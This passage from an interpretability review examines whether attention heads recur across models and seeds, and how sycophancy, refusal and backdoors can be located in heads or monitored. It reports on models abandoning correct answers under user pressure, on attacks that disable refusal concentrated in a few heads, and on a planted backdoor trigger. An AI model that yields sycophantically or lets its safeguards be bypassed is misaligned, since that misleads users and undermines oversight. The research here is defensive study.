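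The shared timing may come more from the training setup than from a universal property of transformers. All the Pythia models use the same data, batch size and context size, and Aoyama and colleagues found that batch and context size largely determine when induction heads form. Model size still had some effect in Trott's runs, where previous-token attention rose earlier and more steeply in larger models and reached a higher peak. The higher peak is partly due to larger models having more heads, since the highest of 384 scores is likely to exceed the highest of 24.

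Very small models can be a poor guide to how larger models do a task, because they may not have mastered it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The 70-million-parameter model differed from the others on several measures, and it solved the task only 30 to 67% of the time, compared with at least 92.9% for the rest.

When Bali and colleagues plotted heads from models of different depths by their outputs, heads at similar relative depths grouped together. The depth of a particular kind of head is less predictable. The strongest previous-token head Xu found is in layer 3 of Pythia 1B, layer 8 of OLMoE and layer 11 of OLMo 1B (counting from zero), though all three models have 16 layers. In OLMo, two of the three induction heads are in layers 2 and 4, so they can't use the output of the head in layer 11. They presumably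 depend on weaker previous-token heads in the first two layers.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more regular pattern. All the Llama models it tested and two Qwen models had a few heads that mattered for many tasks, typically among the last heads of the first or second layer. Removing them often made the models repeat themselves. The similar layers are informative, but independent training gives no reason for a function to end up in a layer's last heads. The models may share ancestry, or some detail of their design may make head order matter. One of these heads, in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, attends overwhelmingly to the opening marker, which is another exception to Xu's suggestion that sinks can't form in the first two layers.

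### Whether larger models have more removable heads

Rivière and Trott's ablations seem to show that redundancy grows with model size, although they disturbed a much smaller share of the larger model's heads. They targeted two of 24 heads in a 14-million-parameter model and six of 384 in a 410-million-parameter model, setting each head's query and key matrices to zero so that it attended equally to all available tokens. In the smaller model's best layer, this removed 21 percentage points more of the intact disambiguation score than doing the same to control heads. In the larger model's best layer, it made no measurable difference.

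Circuit sizes show no clear trend either. In the 2024 Pythia study, larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, but larger models also usually have more heads. Xu argues that induction circuits grow more slowly than the number of heads. Within the Pythia family, though, the circuit has 11 of 384 heads (2.9%) at 410 million parameters and 3 of 128 (2.3%) at 1 billion. Circuit sizes also differ between models of about the same size. Two heads account for nearly all of OLMo 1B's measured induction ability, compared with about six in Pythia 1B.

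Other evidence is mixed. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro could remove a larger share of heads from GPT-2 XL than from two Pythia models, but the Pythia models differ from it in design and training data. Barbero and colleagues found more sink heads in larger Llama models, but many sink heads are useful some of the time. Gupta and colleagues found that larger Pythia models compensated less for lost heads, which would make heads harder to remove. To settle the question, researchers would need to apply one removal method, with the same limit on lost performance, to several sizes and seeds of one model family.

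### How large the tested models are

Studies that compare heads across seeds have used only small models.

| What the study compared | Largest model | Seeds at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns of all heads (Bali and colleagues) | 124 million | 5 |
| Previous-token attention (Trott) | 410 million | 9 |
| Attention to disambiguating words (Rivière and Trott) | 14 million | 9 |
| Effects of removing heads (Xu) | 51 million | 6 |

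Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2-style models with 7 billion parameters, trained from different seeds, but the models' developers have not released the checkpoints. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the table. Above 410 million parameters, the evidence that types of heads recur comes from single runs of different models, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

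## What this means for finding safety-relevant mechanisms

Heads with the same function can appear in different layers from one training run to the next, so one experiment is not enough to show that an unwanted behavior is located in certain heads. Such claims matter because developers may act on them by switching off the heads behind a fault, protecting the heads behind a safeguard during later training, or monitoring certain heads for signs of trouble.

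At least four things should hold before researchers rely on a set of heads as a safety-relevant mechanism. Changing the heads' output must change the behavior, because a head can reflect a behavior without causing it. The effect must hold up when researchers remove the heads together, since self-repair and heads that counteract each other distort the results of removing one at a time. The same heads must matter when the wording and the situation vary. And the result must survive fine-tuning and retraining, or researchers will have to repeat the search whenever the model changes.

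Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, is a good test case because three 2026 studies looked for the attention heads involved in it in different ways. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike et al., 2026) examined models that abandon a correct answer when the user doubts it. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) had a model play characters who give in to social pressure. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying et al., 2026) examined models that adopt a wrong answer because the user has named it.

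### Reading a behavior is easier than changing it

Genadi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then replied to each answer with a polite doubt such as "are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that became wrong in the second reply. To find where the models represent this behavior, they trained linear probes, which classify a weighted sum of activations. The probes had to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it did not. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate at layer 15. Probes on attention heads were accurate for only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers.

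A probe's weights also define a direction in the activations. To steer the models away from sycophancy, the researchers pushed activations along this direction while the models answered. The table gives the resulting sycophancy rates.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
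| Probe direction in heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in feed-forward layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering a few heads worked best in both models, even though a probe could detect the behavior almost perfectly from the residual stream. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 164 questions. If so, Gemma went from 35 reversals in 86 correct answers to 31 in 90, which could easily be chance. Llama went from 44 in 85 to 21 in 84, which is much more convincing, though steering its heads in a random direction also reduced reversals to 38 in 89. On two other sets of questions, steering lowered the rate by 0.9 to 7.6 percentage points.

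The probe's high accuracy may also come partly from detecting apologies. The example dialogues include the model's second reply, which often contains an apology when the model gives in.

In the experiment, probes on individual heads yielded more effective directions than probes on the whole residual stream, but this doesn't show that heads are a better place to intervene in general. In Llama, a head's output enters the stream by addition, so adding a fixed vector to the output has the same effect as adding some fixed vector to the stream at that layer. An intervention on the stream could therefore reproduce head steering exactly.

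### Attention can mislead

Genadi and colleagues also compared the 32 Gemma heads with the most accurate probes and the 32 with the least accurate. The first group attended mostly to the user's doubt and the model's own apologetic wording, while the second spread its attention over the whole dialogue. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by making the model rely less on the user's disagreement. But steering changes a head's output, not where that head attends, so the attention patterns are only indirect evidence for this explanation.

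Results from Jain and colleagues show that such evidence can be badly misleading. They tested Gemma-2-9B-it on 948 situations in which someone presses for agreement, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading figures. They prompted the model to respond as someone who values harmony, someone who seeks approval, someone who fears conflict or, for comparison, a balanced person. They then examined 96 heads in six layers.

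A search based on attention would have selected a head that barely affects the model's output and missed another that had an effect. One head in layer 26 shifted its attention more than any other under all three sycophantic personas, but removing it barely changed the output, so the shift seems to be a consequence of the persona rather than a cause of the behavior. Two heads that the researchers had expected to matter for particular personas also had little effect. The head that ablation identified as most specific to the sycophantic personas had not stood out on any of the six screening measures, five of attention and one of output size.

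### Separating the user's opinion from the answer

Even a causal effect can be ambiguous. If changing a head's output stops a model from repeating a user's wrong answer, the head may carry the user's opinion, or it may carry whatever answer the model is about to give. Switching off the second kind of head would damage correct answers too.

Chen and colleagues separated these possibilities in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used multiple-choice science questions that each model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong choice, for example "I believe the answer is (B)". For comparison, they swapped the letters of the correct choice and a wrong one without stating any opinion. The model's answer then also changes to B, but only because B is now correct. A head that delivers answers should matter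 in both cases, while a head that carries the user's opinion should matter only in the first.

To measure a head's effect, they copied its output at the last token of the plain prompt into a run where the answer had changed. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. The share of the change that the copied output reverses is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}$$

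If $\Delta$ is 4 on the plain prompt, −2 with the opinion and 1 after patching, the head accounts for (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the change.

In Llama, heads from layer 17 of 32 onward had similar effects whether or not the user stated an opinion (a correlation of 0.85), so they seem to retrieve answers in general. In earlier layers, the correlation was 0.26, and some heads had a large effect only when the user stated an opinion. Patching the whole residual stream showed the same order. The opinion reached the last token from about layer 12, and the answer from layer 17.

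The early heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice instead of the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues moved an answer-retrieval head's output to an unrelated question, the answer it carried became more likely there. The effect was about a fifth as large for opinion heads, as you would expect if a later step has to look up what the pointer refers to.

The table shows how strongly each model depended on its opinion heads. All the answers were sycophantic before patching because the researchers chose only questions that drew sycophantic answers. The last two columns come from zeroing one head at a time.

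| Model | Heads patched together | Sycophantic answers left | Largest gain in accuracy with the opinion | Largest loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

Of the three studies, this one gives the strongest causal evidence, because its letter-swap comparison rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It also shows why patching and zeroing can give different results. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts, while zeroing removes everything a head does, which can include several functions. Chen and colleagues measured the side effects of zeroing only on questions of the same kind, so its effect on other abilities is unknown.

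### Removing heads together

Patching heads as a group also tests whether other heads can fully compensate for them. Four heads accounted for most of the sycophancy in Llama, so other heads can't have fully replaced them when the four heads' output changed. But the study did not measure how later components responded, so the group's direct contribution may be larger or smaller than the result suggests.

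Jain and colleagues tested whether attention heads compensate for one another by comparing the damage from removing several heads together with the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. They measured damage as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after removal. Under the harmony-seeking persona, removing their six highest-priority heads together did only 18% as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. They conclude that these heads compensate for one another.

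The measure makes another explanation more likely. Suppose removing head A shifts the logits by $a$ and removing head B shifts them by $b$. If the shifts are small and simply add up, then

$$\text{KL}_{AB} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(a+b) = \text{KL}_A + \text{KL}_B + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

where the variance and covariance are taken over possible next tokens, weighted by their probability. Unrelated shifts give a joint effect equal to the sum, identical shifts give twice the sum, and opposite shifts give less than the sum. Backup heads would produce little damage separately and a lot together, which is the reverse of what Jain and colleagues found. For one pair that they call redundant, removing both heads gave a divergence of 0.004, while removing one of them alone gave 0.011. This fits two heads that push the output in opposite directions.

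For the same reason, the pair labeled synergistic, with a joint effect 1.74 times the sum of the separate effects, could be two heads with similar effects that add up. Removing heads together is therefore informative only if researchers first work out what addition would produce on their chosen measure. The logit margin used in the Mary-and-John experiments is easier to interpret because separate contributions to it add up directly, apart from normalization.

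### Different kinds of pressure

Chen and colleagues repeated the patching with other ways of applying pressure. The table compares the effects of Llama's early heads in each version with their effects in the original.

| How the user applies pressure | Correlation with the original | Shared heads among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| States a wrong answer to an open question | 0.85 | 8 |
| Names a wrong choice after a correct first answer | 0.73 | 8 |
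| Describes a wrong choice without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Expresses doubt but offers no alternative | 0.27 | 4 |

The description test rules out the simplest form of copying, since the opinion and the answer share no content words. But the same heads mattered much less when the user only asked whether the model was sure. Some other heads mattered in that case, and probes could decode the original correct answer from several of them. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. Mistral showed a similar split, but Gemma so rarely changed its answer when asked if it was sure that only 12 usable examples remained.

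Sycophancy covers several behaviors, so a claim about the heads behind it needs to specify which one. A developer who switched off the opinion heads and tested the model only on prompts that state an opinion could conclude that it was no longer sycophantic, even though it might still give in when a user asks "are you sure?"

That helps explain how far the three studies agree. Genadi and colleagues used plain doubt, so we have no reason to expect the attention heads they found to match the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found. Both groups still found a small set of influential heads around the middle of the network. The heads that Chen and colleagues call early are early only relative to answer retrieval.

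Jain and colleagues' results seem to contradict this picture, but they measured a different effect from Chen and colleagues. Jain and colleagues measured any change in the wording of a reply in character. In Gemma-2-9B, their ten leading heads together had only 1.6 to 4.4% of the effect of removing a whole layer's output. Chen and colleagues measured a choice between two answers, and in the same model they reversed more than three quarters of the sycophantic answers by patching only ten heads. Jain and colleagues also tested only 96 of the model's 672 heads, so they may have missed important ones. In both studies, sycophancy in Gemma was fairly spread out. Chen and colleagues had to patch more heads there than in Llama, and Jain and colleagues found no head that mattered mainly for the approval-seeking or conflict-avoiding persona.

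### After fine-tuning and retraining

Only Chen and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning. They tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, and used the same neutral wording of the opinion in both versions. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both, as were nine of the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads. The ten strongest opinion heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Answer retrieval hardly changed, at 0.118 and 0.117. Fine-tuning strengthened an existing opinion mechanism instead of building a new one.

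There is similar evidence for refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that models tuned from the same base share some of the heads that refusal depends on. A developer who has located a mechanism in one version therefore has a good starting point for finding it in the next, but some of the heads may differ. For example, three of the ten leading opinion heads in the tuned Llama model were not among the top ten in its base version.

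Retraining from scratch is a much harder test. A fine-tuned model inherits its base model's weights, so each head has an obvious counterpart, but this isn't true of a model trained from a new seed. None of the three sycophancy studies trained the same model from more than one seed. Chen and colleagues found opinion heads in three separately developed models, which suggests that the mechanism is common, but the number and positions of the heads varied. Only the method for finding the heads, and not the resulting list, seems to carry over to a new model.

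### Spreading a safeguard over more heads

Several studies find that refusal is concentrated in a small share of a model's heads, but they don't always agree on which ones. Two studies of the same Llama 2 model place the heads at different depths, so the search method evidently affects the answer. If the concentration is real, it is a weakness, because interfering with those few heads may disable the safeguard.

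Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried to remove this weakness by randomly dropping heads during safety training. At each training step, every head $h$ in every layer has its output multiplied by

$$m_h = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } \beta \\ \dfrac{1}{1-\beta} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\beta$ set to 0.5, a random half of the heads, on average, write nothing and the rest write twice their usual output, which keeps the expected total the same. The model is still trained to refuse, whichever heads are active. Relying on a few heads therefore fails often during training, and gradient descent favors solutions in which many heads contribute.

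The safety data consisted of 256 harmful instructions and the original model's responses. To preserve other abilities, the researchers also trained on ordinary instructions without dropping any heads, and gave the ordinary instructions 80% of the weight in the training objective. After training, refusal depended on many more heads in all four models tested.

The models also became much harder to manipulate. Before the training, four kinds of automated attack drew harmful responses in 38 to 100% of cases. Afterwards, the rate was at most 2% in three of the models. In the fourth, Qwen2-7B, it ranged from 0.7% to 21%, depending on the attack.

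Across seven tests of general ability, the largest loss was about 2.5 percentage points, and some scores rose slightly. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the models refused changed by less than 2.5 points in either direction, so the gain didn't come from refusing more requests of every kind. When heads were dropped at lower rates, 0.1 and 0.3, the models could overfit and lose noticeably more general ability.

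However, the main comparison is between the trained models and the originals, so some of the robustness may come from the extra safety training rather than from dropping heads. Training a second set of models on the same data without dropping heads would separate the two effects.

### Sturdier but harder to find

Redundancy makes a safeguard sturdier and, for the same reason, harder to locate. Suppose a safeguard works as long as at least one of its heads works, and an attack disables each head independently with a probability of 20%. The attack succeeds 20% of the time if the safeguard has one head and 0.8% of the time if it has three. But a researcher who removes any one of the three heads will see no change in the model's ordinary behavior, and a large model has too many sets of three to test them all.

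Spreading refusal across redundant heads makes the safeguard harder to verify as well as harder to break. An auditor who finds no single head that refusal depends on can't tell from that result whether the safeguard is well distributed or relies on some other component. The extra heads also add less protection if they all depend on the same signal from earlier layers, because an attack that blocks this signal disables all of them at once.

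The same holds for behavior that developers want to remove. Sycophancy was easiest to suppress in Llama, where four heads carried most of the opinion, and harder in Gemma, where it was more spread out. If training spread a harmful behavior over many heads, switching off a few would leave most of it intact. Huang and colleagues dropped heads only on safety data, so future work could test whether dropping heads throughout training makes unwanted behavior equally robust.

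### Intervening on heads or monitoring the residual stream

The best argument for working with heads is that it allows precise interventions. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of components by training on-off gates like those used for pruning. They found a set responsible for refusal, made up of a small share of the heads and some neurons. Training a model to be more helpful often weakens refusal, but when they froze this set's weights during such training, the model kept 96.5% of its safety.

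They also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model produce an attacker's chosen output. Removing a circuit that made up 0.42% of the model cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of general performance. But the search for that circuit used examples containing the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

A monitor only has to detect a behavior, so it can use a signal that doesn't cause the behavior, provided the two reliably occur together. The residual stream is a good place to monitor because it contains the sum of what all the heads have written. If one head takes over a job from another and writes in the same direction, a monitor on the stream gives the same reading, while a monitor on the first head misses what the second head writes.

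The approval-seeking persona that Jain and colleagues studied is easy to read in the residual stream, but no head was selectively responsible for its effect, so there is no obvious head to switch off. Adding eight directions to the neutral model's residual stream reproduced 98% of the persona's measured effect. Removing such directions while the persona was active did very little, probably because the same information was available elsewhere in the stream.

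Directions in the residual stream may be more stable than individual heads, but the sycophancy studies offer little evidence of this. None tested whether a direction survives retraining, and models trained from different seeds can store the same information along different directions. Even without retraining, Jain and colleagues' probes distinguished the three personas perfectly but did not transfer well to situations that encouraged the same behavior without a persona prompt. Accuracy at layer 22 reached 81.7% after the researchers corrected for a constant offset. A developer would therefore need to recheck a monitor based on directions, like a list of heads, after each change to the model and on realistic inputs.

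Research priorities are moving toward monitoring. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was shifting away from its long-term goal of fully explaining models by breaking them into components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now favors work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the models' output may miss misbehavior. The team therefore wants better monitors that inspect activations directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

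Some new tools don't refer to heads. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved lens that translates the activations at each layer into concepts. It estimates how small changes at that layer affect what comes later, averages these estimates over many texts, and discards groups of activations that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

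Head-level studies can still show what such a monitor might miss. In Llama, the user's opinion reached the last token about five layers before the answer did, which in principle leaves time to detect sycophancy before the model settles on an answer. But an older lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream, showed nothing in those layers, because the opinion was present only as a pointer to one of the choices. Chen and colleagues found this pointer by patching. We don't yet know whether the newer lenses can read such pointers, and the opinion heads would be a good place to test them.
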